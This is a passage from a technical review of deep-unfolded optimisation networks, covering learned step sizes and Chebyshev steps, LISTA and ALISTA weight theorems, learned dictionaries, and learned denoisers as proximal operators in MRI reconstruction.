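When the networks had the correct objective, all four reached about the same error in ten layers. The most interpretable design had the fewest parameters, and the millions of extra parameters in larger networks brought no clear benefit. The classical solver, with hand-tuned settings, took more than 100,000 iterations to converge.

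Part of this large speed-up probably comes from the choice of baseline. The classical solver seems to have used the same threshold throughout, and Cai and colleagues note that a fixed threshold gives only sublinear convergence. If the error after k iterations is proportional to 1/k, for instance, each further decimal place takes ten times as many iterations. They prove that suitably chosen thresholds make the algorithm converge linearly, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each iteration. Those thresholds depend on the unknown background, so the paper's method learns them from examples. Other classical methods for this problem also converge linearly, and a comparison with one of them would better show what training adds.

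The networks differed more when Shlezinger and colleagues gave them a noisy version of the objective's parameters. The network that trained Ψ was clearly the most accurate. The network with neural modules used the noisy objective only as a starting point but had trouble moving away from it. All four still outperformed the classical solver.

The winning network had an advantage in this test because it could adjust the part of the objective that describes how the data arose. Its success does not show that it recovered the true transform, because Shlezinger and colleagues scored only the error in the background. The network could also learn ten different versions of Ψ, although a single Ψ generated the data. Someone would have to compare the learned matrices with that Ψ to find out whether any of them were correct.

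## Learned step sizes and thresholds

Shlezinger and colleagues call a network fully interpretable when it trains only settings such as step sizes. However, the trained values are often quite different from those recommended in optimisation theory.

### Step sizes that zigzag

Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, trained 25 step sizes for gradient descent on a least-squares problem with 300 unknowns. After 20 to 25 steps, the error was falling much more steeply than with the best constant step. The trained sizes jumped up and down from one layer to the next, which conventional theory did not explain.

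Trained steps can also exceed the limit for a constant step. On a least-squares problem, gradient descent with a constant step converges only if the step is below 2/L, where L is again the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. ISTA's usual limit of 1/L is stricter. When Nagahisa and colleagues trained ISTA's steps on its own objective, the step sizes zigzagged around 2.1/L for the first 40 layers.

### The error as a polynomial

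Takabe and Wadayama's explanation starts from what one step does to the error, meaning the distance from the solution. Split the error into parts along the eigenvectors of HᵀH. A gradient step of size μ multiplies the part with eigenvalue λ by 1 − μλ. After T steps of sizes μ₁ to μ_T, the total factor is

p(λ) = (1 − μ₁λ)(1 − μ₂λ) ··· (1 − μ_Tλ)

This is a polynomial in λ that equals 1 at λ = 0 and 0 at each 1/μₖ, so choosing the step sizes amounts to choosing where it crosses zero. Suppose the designer knows only the smallest and largest eigenvalues. A cautious choice is then to make the largest value of |p(λ)| between them as small as possible. The best polynomial for this is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which swings between equally high peaks and troughs. Its zeros give the step sizes:

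1/μₖ = (λ_max + λ_min)/2 + (λ_max − λ_min)/2 · cos((2k − 1)π/(2T))

Takabe and Wadayama call these Chebyshev steps. For T = 1 the formula gives 2/(λ_max + λ_min), the best constant step.

Take two steps and eigenvalues from 1 to 9. The Chebyshev steps are 0.128 and 0.460, and the best constant step is 0.2. The error is multiplied by these factors:

| Eigenvalue | Step of 0.128 | Step of 0.460 | Both steps | Two steps of 0.2 |
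|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.36 | −1.30 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.15 | −3.14 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The larger step is about twice the constant-step limit of 2/9, or 0.222. It more than triples the error at eigenvalue 9, and ten such steps would multiply that error by about 94,000. The pair still reduces the error there, because the smaller step cuts it to 15 per cent. The pair reduces error less than the constant step does in the middle of the range, but its worst-case error factor is 0.47 instead of 0.64.

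Longer sequences converge faster. The worst-case factor per step is 0.8 for the best constant step, 0.69 on average for the pair and 0.52 for a sequence of 15. As the sequence length T grows, the factor approaches 0.5, the best rate that methods using only gradients can guarantee on such problems. Momentum methods reach the same rate.

### Trained steps against Chebyshev steps

Takabe and Wadayama trained sequences of 6 and 15 steps on random problems with eigenvalues from about 1 to 9. They ran the training five times, each with a new matrix and random seed. When sorted by size, the trained steps were nearly the same in all five runs and were close to the Chebyshev steps, especially the small ones. The match was better for 15 steps than for 6.

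The trained step sizes were unlikely to match the Chebyshev steps exactly, because training reduces the average error over all the eigenvectors rather than the worst-case error. The error can therefore be larger where there are few eigenvalues. *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent* (2020), an earlier version of the work, proves that the worst-case factor is at most a constant times the square root of the training loss, so a low loss guarantees a good worst case, but not the best one. With six steps, the worst-case factor was 0.074 for the trained sequence, 0.029 for Chebyshev steps and 0.262 for the constant step.

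After 15 steps, the trained sequence was slightly more accurate than the Chebyshev steps. When both sequences were repeated in cycles for a longer run, the Chebyshev steps converged faster. They also need no training data if the largest and smallest eigenvalues are known.

The zigzag comes from how the network was trained. The factors in p(λ) can be multiplied in any order, so 15 different steps can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion ways with the same final output. Takabe and Wadayama trained the network one layer at a time and found that the order depended on the initial value of each new step. They reproduced the zigzag for 11 steps by choosing, each time a layer was added, the arrangement of Chebyshev steps closest to the current values.

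In the example above, the one-layer network has a step of 0.2. If the second step starts at 0.3, the arrangement closest to the starting values is 0.128 followed by 0.460. If it starts at 0.1, the order is reversed. The order therefore reflects the starting values rather than a learned strategy of combining small and large steps. In ISTA, the order affects the result because soft thresholding comes between the gradient steps. In plain gradient descent, it still affects the intermediate outputs, and Takabe and Wadayama found that a bad order produced values large enough to risk rounding errors.

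### A single step in isolation

A reader can learn very little from a single step size taken out of such a sequence. Adding a third layer to the example replaces both earlier Chebyshev steps with three new ones, 0.118, 0.2 and 0.651. If a user applies these from largest to smallest and stops after two, the error at eigenvalue 9 nearly quadruples, whereas the third step would have reduced it to a quarter of its original size.

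Changing a step size may also not have its usual effect. In ordinary gradient descent, halving a constant step makes the algorithm slower but less likely to diverge. Halving the smaller Chebyshev step in the pair, from 0.128 to 0.064, would make the repeated pair diverge, because the two steps together would multiply the error at eigenvalue 9 by 1.34 instead of 0.47.

The two step sizes are easier to interpret together. Their reciprocals, 7.83 and 2.17, average to 5, which is the middle of the eigenvalue range, and the difference between the reciprocals determines the range's width. The two step sizes are therefore enough to work out that the eigenvalues run from 1 to 9. Trained steps would give a rougher estimate because they only approximate the formula.

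### Larger steps for sparse signals

In *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019) identified sparsity as another reason for large steps. They studied networks that approximate the Lasso solution, which is the minimiser of ISTA's objective. ISTA's usual step of 1/L is safe for any signal, but if only a few entries of s are nonzero, only the matching columns of H affect the calculation. The largest eigenvalue for those columns alone, L_S, is never larger than L, so a step of 1/L_S is at least as large as the usual one. It still lowers the objective provided no new entry becomes nonzero.

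Suppose H has two columns of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8. Then L = 1.8 and the usual step, 1/L, is 0.56. If only one entry is nonzero, L_S = 1 and the step can be 1. The gain is larger in bigger problems. By Ablin and colleagues' formula for large random matrices, with four times as many unknowns as measurements and a tenth of the entries nonzero, the step can be about 3.4 times the usual one. Sparsity is probably also why a constant step of 2.1/L, slightly above the usual limit of 2/L, converged in most of Nagahisa and colleagues' simulations.

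Computing L_S for every set of nonzero entries takes too long in large problems, so Ablin and colleagues trained one step size per layer, using the Lasso objective as the loss. In a 20-layer network for a small problem, the trained steps grew with the values of 1/L_S for each layer's outputs. These steps are more closely linked to a classical quantity than a single Chebyshev step is, although L_S differs between inputs and each layer has to use the same step for all of them.

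They also compared this network with LISTA on problems with 64 measurements and 256 unknowns, where each LISTA layer had 16,386 trainable numbers. They scaled the inputs so that a penalty of ρ = 1 would make every entry of the solution zero. At ρ = 0.8, where solutions are very sparse, the network with one trainable number per layer was the most accurate. At ρ = 0.1, LISTA did better because the solutions had too many nonzero entries to permit large steps.

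### The last layers of a network that converges

Ablin and colleagues' main theorem concerns LISTA itself. They write a layer as

s ← soft(s − αWᵀ(Hs − x), βρ)

where W, α and β are trainable. This is already a restricted form of LISTA, in which a single matrix W replaces the two original ones. The theorem takes ever deeper networks and makes two main assumptions. The parameters of successive layers must settle towards fixed values, and the output must approach the Lasso solution for every suitably scaled input, with the largest error over all of them going to zero. The columns of H must also have length 1 and all be different. Then αW approaches βH, which turns the layer into an ordinary ISTA iteration with step size β.

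The proof rests on the fact that a layer at the limit must leave every Lasso solution unchanged. Let r = x − Hs be the remaining mismatch at a solution, and let entry j be positive. The conditions for a minimum say that Hⱼᵀr = ρ, where Hⱼ is column j. For the layer to leave the entry alone, αWⱼᵀr must equal βρ. Subtracting β times the first equation from the second gives

(αWⱼ − βHⱼ)ᵀr = 0

Inputs close to column j produce mismatches that point in enough directions to force αWⱼ − βHⱼ itself to be zero.

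In a 40-layer network trained on a problem with 20 unknowns, the difference between αW and βH did shrink towards zero in the deep layers. The theorem also explains why a method with analytic weights, which computes W from H by a different rule, failed to reach the Lasso solution in the same experiments.

The theorem applies only to the final layers of a deep network. It does not restrict the matrices in the early layers, which provide most of the speed-up. Practical networks often have only 10 to 20 layers, which may be too few for the limit to matter. The theorem also does not predict the final step size.

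### Thresholds and the training target

ISTA sets its threshold to the step size times the penalty ρ, so dividing the threshold by the step size recovers ρ. Under the conditions of Ablin and colleagues' theorem, this still works in the last layers of a trained network. It doesn't work when the network is trained to reproduce the true signal.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* that if a LISTA network's outputs converge to the true signal for every sufficiently sparse signal when there is no noise, its thresholds must tend to zero. A threshold that stayed positive would keep pulling the large entries towards zero, as ISTA does when it returns 2 for a true signal of 3.

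Early layers still need a threshold to remove false entries. Suppose H has two columns of length 1 with an overlap of 0.3, the true signal is (1, 0) and the step size is 1. If the estimate starts at zero, the first gradient step gives (1, 0.3), where the 0.3 is false. A threshold of 0.3 removes it and leaves (0.7, 0). The second gradient step gives (1, 0.09), so a threshold of 0.09 is enough and leaves (0.91, 0). After the third step, a threshold of 0.027 leaves (0.973, 0). If the threshold stayed at 0.3, the estimate would stay at (0.7, 0), which is the Lasso solution for ρ = 0.3.

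Chen and colleagues interpret the falling thresholds as a path of Lasso penalties. A larger penalty speeds up convergence but makes the answer less accurate, so a network can start with a large penalty and end with a small one. They also prove that some sequence of weights and thresholds makes the error shrink by a constant factor per layer, down to a floor set by the noise. In a 16-layer network trained without noise on signals with 500 entries, the learned thresholds fell towards zero.

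A tiny threshold in the last layer therefore means that the network was trained on the true signals and that the earlier layers have already removed most of the false entries, not that the signals have many nonzero entries or that sparsity matters little. The result for noise-free data doesn't show how far thresholds should fall when the measurements are noisy.

In Nagahisa and colleagues' networks, training can change only the step sizes. The threshold is still the step size times ρ, so the network cannot lower one without lowering the other. When trained on the true signals, the network learned large steps for about the first 20 layers and small ones after that, without the zigzag that appeared under the Lasso objective. The late steps are probably small because the algorithm's own objective would lead the estimate away from the true signal, so large steps would undo the earlier progress.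 In the scalar example, an estimate that has reached the true value of 3 drops to 2 after one ISTA step of size 1, but only to 2.99 after a step of size 0.01.

### Schedules beyond the theory

The Chebyshev formula assumes a quadratic objective. Kawamura and Takabe (2024), in *Accelerating Convergence of Stein Variational Gradient Descent via Deep Unfolding*, tried it on an algorithm that moves a set of points until they match a probability distribution. They compared freely trained steps with Chebyshev steps computed from two trainable extreme eigenvalues. To reach the same accuracy on a simple distribution with two peaks, the algorithm needed about 20 iterations with free steps, 30 with Chebyshev steps and 200 with a fixed step. The two trained versions performed almost equally on a classification task, and the free steps were better at fitting a small neural network.

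Two trained numbers thus gave much of the benefit, but their meaning is less certain than in the quadratic case. They would correspond to real eigenvalues for a single point and a Gaussian distribution. In the actual tasks the eigenvalues are hard to compute, so Kawamura and Takabe trained the two numbers instead, and did not compare them with any reference values.

Some recent work checks learned schedules against theory. *Computationally Efficient Sparse Signal Recovery via Linear Sketching and Deep Unfolding* (Tokumura, Nakai-Kasai and Wadayama, 2026) alternates full ISTA steps with steps that need less computation and use a random compression of the measurements. It proves that suitable step sizes and thresholds bring the estimate close to the true signal at a linear rate, and it reports that its experiments agree with the analysis. This agreement is reassuring, but the proof gives sufficient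 conditions, which many different schedules could satisfy. Chebyshev steps are a stricter test because the formula predicts each value.

Some researchers call learned parameters interpretable before anyone has explained them. *Slack-Free Deep-Unfolded Combinatorial Optimization Solver for Inequality Constraints* (Hagiwara, Arai and Takabe, 2026) describes learned step sizes as "easy to interpret" because they correspond directly to those of the original algorithm. The solver packs a knapsack by sampling possible selections of items. After each round, it adjusts the penalty on weight by the step size times the gap between the knapsack's capacity and the average sampled weight. With trained steps, it found the best selection in all 500 test problems within 15 rounds, while a fixed step needed about 30 rounds for nearly all of them. The learned steps varied strongly from round to round, and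 Hagiwara and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

In their equations, each round multiplies a small change in u by 1 minus the product of the step size and a quantity proportional to the variance of the sampled weights. This factor has the same form as 1 − μλ, with the variance in place of the eigenvalue. But the Chebyshev formula does not carry over directly, because the variance changes between rounds and between problems.

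## Learned weight matrices in unfolded sparse recovery

ISTA multiplies the measurements x by W₁ = μHᵀ and the current estimate s by W₂ = I − μHᵀH, so the two matrices always satisfy W₂ = I − W₁H. LISTA does not preserve this relation once training starts. Monga and colleagues remark that it is hard to picture LISTA's best parameters because they are learned from data. Several later theorems narrow down the possibilities.

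### The coupling theorem

In 2018, Chen and colleagues proved that the relation between the matrices must return in the deep layers of a LISTA network that converges to the true signal. They assume that there is no noise, and that each signal has at most n nonzero entries of limited size, where n is at least 2. The matrices W₂ must stay bounded. As the number of layers grows, the largest error over all such signals must also go to zero. Then

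W₂ − (I − W₁H) → 0

and the thresholds tend to zero, as described earlier.

Both conclusions follow from the fact that a layer at the limit must leave every true signal s* unchanged. Since x = Hs*, this means that on the nonzero entries

(W₂ + W₁H − I)s* = β · sign(s*)

where β is the threshold and sign(s*) contains only 1s and −1s. If the signal doubles, the left side doubles but the right side stays the same, so both must be zero. The threshold is therefore zero, and so is the matrix in brackets. The theorem needs n to be at least 2 because a signal with one nonzero entry tests only the diagonal of that matrix.

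The theorem puts little constraint on W₁ itself. With one unknown and H = 1, it requires only that the two weights add up to 1, so 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy it, as do 0.9 and 0.1. W₁ need not resemble Hᵀ, whereas Ablin and colleagues showed that it must in networks that converge to the Lasso solution. The form of the learned matrix therefore depends on the training target, even in the limit.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between W₂ and I − W₁H in the 16-layer LISTA whose thresholds fell towards zero. Each training signal had 500 entries, about 50 of them nonzero, and 250 measurements. The gap shrank towards zero in the later layers, as the theorem predicts. A small gap is weaker evidence if the network is initialized with ISTA's matrices, because the gap is then zero in every layer before training.

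### Mutual coherence and the rate of convergence

Imposing the relation in every layer removes W₂ and gives

s ← soft(s + Wᵀ(x − Hs), β), with W = W₁ᵀ

This cuts the number of trainable parameters in the 16-layer network from 6 million to 2 million. Chen and colleagues found that the final error stayed the same and the intermediate outputs became more accurate.

The proof that this coupled network can converge quickly uses mutual coherence, the largest overlap between two different columns of H when all columns have length 1. If two columns overlap strongly, it is hard to tell which entry of s produced a measurement, but W can reduce this confusion. Suppose the columns of H are h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which overlap by 0.8. The vector w₁ = (1, −4/3) overlaps h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 0, so it detects the first entry without interference from the second. However, w₁ is 1.67 times as long as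 h₁, so it amplifies noise by that factor.

When there are more unknowns than measurements, no W can remove all the interference. Let m be the smallest achievable value of the largest overlap between a column of W and a non-matching column of H, with matching columns kept at an overlap of 1. If the entries of the current estimate have a total absolute error E, interference at an entry that should be zero is at most mE. A threshold of mE therefore removes every false entry. Each of the n true entries suffers interference from the other n − 1 and also loses up to mE to the threshold. Adding these up gives

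new E ≤ m(n − 1)E + n · mE = m(2n − 1)E

After k layers, the error is at most nB · [m(2n − 1)]ᵏ, where B is the largest allowed size of an entry. For m = 0.05, each layer multiplies this bound by 0.45 when n = 5 and by 0.95 when n = 10. When n = 11, the factor is 1.05, so the bound grows with each layer and no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

The usual experiments are well outside this range. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) points out that with 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, m cannot be below 0.0447. The guarantee then covers at most 11 nonzero entries, but the standard test signals have about 50. For 50 entries, the formula allows the error to grow at least 4.4-fold in each layer. Trained networks still recover such signals well, so the theorem does not explain their success.

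### ALISTA: a matrix computed from H

The best W in this argument depends only on H, so it needs no training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, used this to replace the learned matrices with a single computed one. They minimise the sum of the squared overlaps, which is easier than minimising the largest one. If HHᵀ is invertible, standard calculus gives column i of the answer as

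wᵢ = (HHᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ / (hᵢᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ)

H transmits some directions more strongly than others, which forces ISTA to take small steps. The factor (HHᵀ)⁻¹ compensates for this unevenness. *Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead* (2022) also gives a direct solution and extends the theory to signals whose nonzero entries come in blocks.

Training then sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer, or 32 numbers in a 16-layer network. This training took six minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for a network with a learned W in every layer. In Liu and colleagues' test on noise-free data, ALISTA had the lowest error after the last layer, while ISTA and FISTA had reduced the error only slightly. The original LISTA was clearly the worst of the four trained networks. However, the other three also used support selection, which exempts the largest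 entries from thresholding so that they do not shrink, and this probably accounts for part of their advantage.

*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) compares the methods without support selection, using 256 measurements, 512 unknowns and slight noise. After ten layers, the median errors were:

| Method | Trained numbers | Error (decibels) | Error as share of signal energy |
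|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | 0 | −0.39 | 91% |
| FISTA | 0 | −1.78 | 66% |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | −1.98 | 63% |
| One learned W for all layers | 131,092 | −36.08 | 0.025% |
| ALISTA | 20 | −33.50 | 0.045% |

LISTA could have matched ALISTA exactly, since setting its matrices to γWᵀ and I − γWᵀH, where γ is the step size, turns each layer into an ALISTA layer. Training did not find these good parameters. The paper attributes this to its training method, which minimises a guaranteed upper limit on the error. That limit includes a penalty that is harder to keep small with millions of weights. LISTA does much better with ordinary training, so the table reflects how hard the network is to train more than what it can represent.

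Liu and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, no LISTA network in a broad class can converge faster than linearly, so learning the matrices cannot give a better order of convergence than computing them. But the bound is very loose. For signals with up to 50 nonzero entries, it allows the error to shrink by a factor of more than 10²³ per layer, so a learned matrix could in principle be far better than the computed one.

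The 32 trained numbers are easier to check against theory than millions of weights. In the proof, the ratio of threshold to step size is proportional to the largest remaining error over all signals. In the trained network, this ratio followed the largest remaining error on the test set from layer to layer. Almost none of the output's energy was in entries that should have been zero.

### From 32 numbers to three

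A threshold large enough for the worst signal is too large for most others. Behrens and colleagues therefore used a small LSTM to choose the step size and threshold for each signal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA*, replaced the learned choice with formulas. In their network, HyperLISTA, the step size is always 1, and each layer computes three other quantities from its current estimate:

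- threshold = c₁ · m · ‖H⁺(Hs − x)‖₁
- momentum = c₂ · m · (number of nonzero entries in s)
- number of entries exempt from thresholding = c₃ · log(‖H⁺x‖₁ / ‖H⁺(Hs − x)‖₁), up to a cap

H⁺, the pseudoinverse of H, converts the mismatch in the measurements into a rough estimate of the error in s. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous change to the next one. Only c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on training data, and a simple grid search is enough to set them.

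These constants have clear effects (raising c₁, for example, raises every threshold), but they do not have true values in the way that a resistance does. If the layer had the exact error, the theory's threshold would correspond to c₁ = 1 in the noise-free case. A tuned c₁ therefore reflects both how inaccurate the estimate is and how conservative the theory is.

HyperLISTA was the most accurate network in the paper's comparison, both under the training conditions and when the test signals had more nonzero entries, larger entries or added noise. Its constants, tuned on 16 layers, still worked with 40, while ALISTA did not extend well to more layers when it reused its last layer's parameters.

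The paper also proves that parameters chosen separately for each signal can make convergence superlinear, so that each layer removes a larger share of the error than the one before. The earlier limit applies to a single set of parameters for all signals, so the two results are consistent. The ideal parameters depend on the unknown signal. The fast phase comes from conjugate gradients, a classical solver for linear equations, which the network switches to once it has located the nonzero entries. In one example with 100 unknowns, the switch came after the 12th layer, and the error then fell much faster.

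### The gap between existence and training

The coupling theorem describes an infinite sequence of layers and does not restrict any finite part of it. For example, any 16 layers, however badly trained, can be followed by a layer with both matrices set to zero. That layer outputs zero, so a sequence of good layers can start from there and converge to the true signal, and the whole network still satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Only measurement can show whether the matrices in a practical network of 10 to 20 layers are close to the limit.

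The convergence theorem constructs suitable parameters but does not show that gradient descent will reach them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2018 proof that trained thresholds may let through false entries that the constructed ones would remove, although these entries are small in practice.

They trained each new layer alone, then together with all the earlier ones, and multiplied the learning rates of the finished layers by 0.3 before adding the next. By the time they trained the 16th layer, the first layer's learning rate had fallen by a factor of about 70 million. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one referee suggested that this procedure might explain the improvement over LISTA. The final paper uses it for every trained network, including LISTA, which largely answers the objection. Each layer was trained to predict the signal when it was the last one,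 although another referee, interested that the early layers predicted well, assumed they had not been trained to do so.

Even ALISTA's few parameters depend on how the network is trained. ALISTA did worse in the 2021 experiments than Liu and colleagues had reported, and the HyperLISTA paper attributes this to training on 51,200 signals instead of an unlimited supply.

### Learned dictionaries

So far we have assumed that H is known. In sparse coding, H is often a dictionary of patterns that also has to be learned. Its columns cannot be determined uniquely, because swapping two columns along with the matching entries of s, or reversing the sign of a column and its entry, leaves Hs and the sparsity penalty unchanged. A column's number is therefore as arbitrary as a hidden unit's, but the column's content can still be recognisable, for instance as an edge in an image patch. Anyone comparing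 two learned dictionaries has to match their columns first.

Scale is a more serious problem, because multiplying a column of H by ten and dividing the matching entry of s by ten leaves Hs unchanged but makes that entry's penalty ten times smaller. Without a limit on the length of the columns, training can keep lowering the penalty without making s any sparser. Researchers usually fix the length at 1, so the size of an entry is meaningful only relative to that convention.

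A network may also contain more than one dictionary. In a test on photographs, Chen and colleagues first learned a dictionary of 512 patterns, then added a final layer that started from this dictionary and trained along with the rest. With measurements equal to 20 per cent of the number of pixels, the coupled network with support selection scored 28.25 decibels and ordinary LISTA scored 28.17, so the restriction did not reduce image quality. But training could move the final layer away from the original dictionary, and good images would not show which of the two described the photographs better.

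When each layer has its own matrices, they may not correspond to any dictionary. Apart from the thresholding, a LISTA layer is a gradient step on some objective only if W₂ is symmetric, as it is in ISTA. Training does not preserve this symmetry. Even if W₂ were symmetric in every layer, the layers could correspond to different objectives, as Shlezinger and colleagues warn. HyperLISTA preserves the symmetry by choosing W = GᵀGH for a computed matrix G, so its basic step lowers ½‖G(Hs − x)‖², the original data term with the mismatches reweighted. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) describes networks that train only the dictionary and share it across all layers, which leaves one H to inspect.

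### A wrong measurement matrix

Learned weights can also hide an error in a matrix the designer believes is known. Suppose a device multiplies a signal by 1.2 but its designer assumes H = 1. A one-layer coupled network that starts from zero and has no threshold multiplies the measurement by w, so training on true signals gives w = 0.83. The output is correct, and the weight looks like an ordinary step size. If the user moves the network to a device with H = 1, every output is 17 per cent too low. This flexibility helps when the model is wrong, as in Shlezinger and colleagues' test with a noisy objective, but nothing in the network indicates that the weight includes a correction.

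The weights of a fully trained LISTA can reveal an error in the assumed measurement matrix if the network is deep enough. In the limit of increasing depth, they satisfy W₁H = I − W₂, where H is the true measurement matrix. For example, final scalar weights of w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4 give H = (1 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.2. The same calculation works for matrices if the columns of W₁ are linearly independent. This would directly test whether the learned weights contain the true measurement matrix, but it depends on the last layers being close to the limit.

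Because ALISTA computes W from the assumed H, it is much less able to correct an error in that matrix. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random changes to H with a standard deviation of up to 0.02, about a third of the typical size of its entries. Even after training on such data, ALISTA did worse than FISTA. A version that used a small network to compute a new W for each changed H did better than FISTA, but it needed the changed matrix as an input. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) likewise takes the dictionary as an input along with the signal. ISTA needs no such addition, since the user can put the new H into its formula.

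## Learned denoisers, and whether the layers still lower an objective

ISTA's soft thresholding is the proximal operator of a known penalty, the sum of absolute values. That penalty is too simple for most real images, so designers of imaging networks often replace the proximal step with a trained neural network. This usually improves the images, but the trained network may not correspond to any penalty, in which case the layers have no complete objective to lower.

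### Scanner physics and a learned correction

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records an image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. Recording all of them is slow, so an accelerated scan records only some, about an eighth at 8× acceleration. Reconstruction then means finding an image x that makes

½‖Ax − y‖² + R(x)

small. Here y holds the recorded frequencies, A applies a Fourier transform and keeps only the frequencies that the scanner measured, and R penalises implausible images. Qi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAT*, give the layer that many unfolded networks use for this problem. With its scale factors simplified, it is

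x ← x − ηAᴴ(Ax − y) + Φ(x)

The matrix Aᴴ turns frequencies back into an image, and Φ is a convolutional neural network. The term with η is the data-consistency step. In a scanner with one receiver coil, it moves the image's value at each measured frequency a fraction η of the way towards the recorded value and doesn't change the values at other frequencies. Reconstruction usually starts with zeros at the unmeasured frequencies, so Φ supplies everything the final image contains there.

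The Fourier transform and the list of measured frequencies are unchanged from the classical method. The step size η keeps its role, but training sets its value. The rest of each layer consists of ordinary network weights. E2E-VarNet, a widely used network of this kind, has about 7.8 million weights per layer, judging by the parameter counts in *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (Mëhillaj and Konukoglu, 2026).

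One of their tests shows that A also keeps much of its effect. They measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where an extra decibel means about 21 per cent less squared error. On the cleaner knee scans, E2E-VarNet scored 29.90 decibels at 8× acceleration. The same trained network scored 31.96 when given twice as many frequencies and the matching A. A network trained for the denser scans scored 32.41, so changing A without retraining achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain.

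### The symmetry test

The classical algorithm for this objective follows each data-consistency step with the proximal operator of R, which maps an image y to the z that minimises ½‖z − y‖² + R(z). If R is the negative logarithm of an image's probability, this z is the most probable clean image behind a noisy y. Researchers therefore replace the proximal operator with a denoising network. They can train the network separately and then insert it, an approach called plug-and-play, or train it together with the other layers.

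A good denoiser need not be a proximal operator, however. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *A characterization of proximity operators*, start from a theorem by Moreau. It states that a map f is the proximal operator of a convex penalty exactly when it meets two conditions:

- f is the gradient of a convex function ψ (or a subgradient, where ψ has a kink).
- f does not expand distances, so ‖f(y) − f(y′)‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖ for all y and y′.

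For a smooth map, the first condition requires a symmetric Jacobian J, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the response of output pixel i to input pixel j. *Asymptotic errors for convex penalized linear regression beyond Gaussian matrices* (2020) contains a short derivation for smooth convex penalties. At the minimum, f(y) + ∇R(f(y)) = y. Differentiating both sides gives J + HJ = I, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, so

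J = (I + H)⁻¹

Since H is symmetric, J is too. If R is convex, H has no negative eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of J lie between 0 and 1.

It is easy to write down a map that fails. Let f multiply a two-pixel image by

[0.5 0.4; 0 0.5]

This map shrinks every distance by at least a quarter, so it meets the second condition. But the second input pixel affects the first output pixel, while the first input pixel does not affect the second output pixel. If f were the gradient of some ψ, adding up ψ's slopes along every route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would give the same total. Going through (1, 0) gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but through (0, 1) the total is 0.25 + 0.65 = 0.9. No such ψ exists, so f is not the proximal operator of any penalty, convex or not.

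An image of 320 by 320 pixels has about five billion pairs of pixels, and the two responses in each pair must match at every input. Ordinary training does not enforce this. A user can look for violations without writing out J by choosing random images u and v and comparing uᵀJv with vᵀJu. If the two values differ by more than rounding error, the network is not a proximal operator. A similar test applies to the correction Φ in the MRI layer, which replaces a gradient step on R rather than a proximal step. Φ need not be the gradient of a convex function, but its Jacobian must still be symmetric for any penalty to exist.

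Gribonval and Nikolova proved that two hand-designed rules for "social sparsity" are, like some neural networks, generally not proximal operators. These rules shrink each coefficient according to its neighbours. Researchers had already used them successfully, so a method can be useful even if its rule is not a proximal operator.

### Non-convex penalties and learned proximal networks

Gribonval and Nikolova also showed that dropping Moreau's second condition gives exactly the proximal operators of all penalties, including non-convex ones. For instance, f(y) = 1.25y expands distances but is the proximal operator of −0.1x². Images need non-convex penalties because a blend of two plausible images is often less plausible than either.

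Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023), in *What's in a Prior?*, built networks that pass the relaxed test by design. They start with a network ψ that takes an image and returns a single number. Its layers are

z₁ = g(H₁y + b₁), zₖ = g(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + Hₖy + bₖ)

The entries of Wₖ and the final layer's weights cannot be negative, and g is a smooth convex function that never decreases. This makes ψ convex. The denoiser is the gradient of ψ, f = ∇ψ, which backpropagation computes. Its Jacobian is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ, so it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

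The penalty can then be read out, up to a constant, from

R(f(y)) = yᵀf(y) − ½‖f(y)‖² − ψ(y)

We can check the formula using soft thresholding with a threshold of 1, which maps y = 3 to 2 and has ψ(3) = ½(3 − 1)² = 2. The formula gives 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, which is the absolute value of the output. For an image that is not already an output of f, the user first has to find the y that f maps to it. Fang and colleagues add a small quadratic term to ψ so that exactly one such y exists, and find it by convex optimisation.

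If each layer of a network ends with f, the forward pass therefore computes almost everything needed to plot the full objective at each layer. The plot is meaningful only if the layers share one f and one step size. Taking a data-consistency step of size η and then applying f is a classical step for minimizing ½‖Ax − y‖² + R(x)/η, so layers with different step sizes would be lowering different objectives.

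A denoiser can pass the test and still have the wrong penalty R, because the architecture guarantees only that R acts as a penalty, and its values depend on the training loss. A denoiser trained on squared error learns the average of the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one, and one trained on absolute error learns the median. The proximal operator of the true penalty returns the most probable clean image. Fang and colleagues therefore designed a loss, proximal matching, that rewards only outputs within a small tolerance of the clean image, and they reduced the tolerance during training. They proved that this loss selects the correct operator as the tolerance approaches zero. On numbers drawn from a distribution whose true penalty is |x|, the learned penalty came close to |x| with this loss but not with squared or absolute error.

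For images, nobody knows the true penalty. A penalty learned from handwritten digits rose as Fang and colleagues added noise or blur, and it was higher for blends of two digits than for the digits themselves. This shows that the learned penalty ranks images sensibly, but not that its values are correct.

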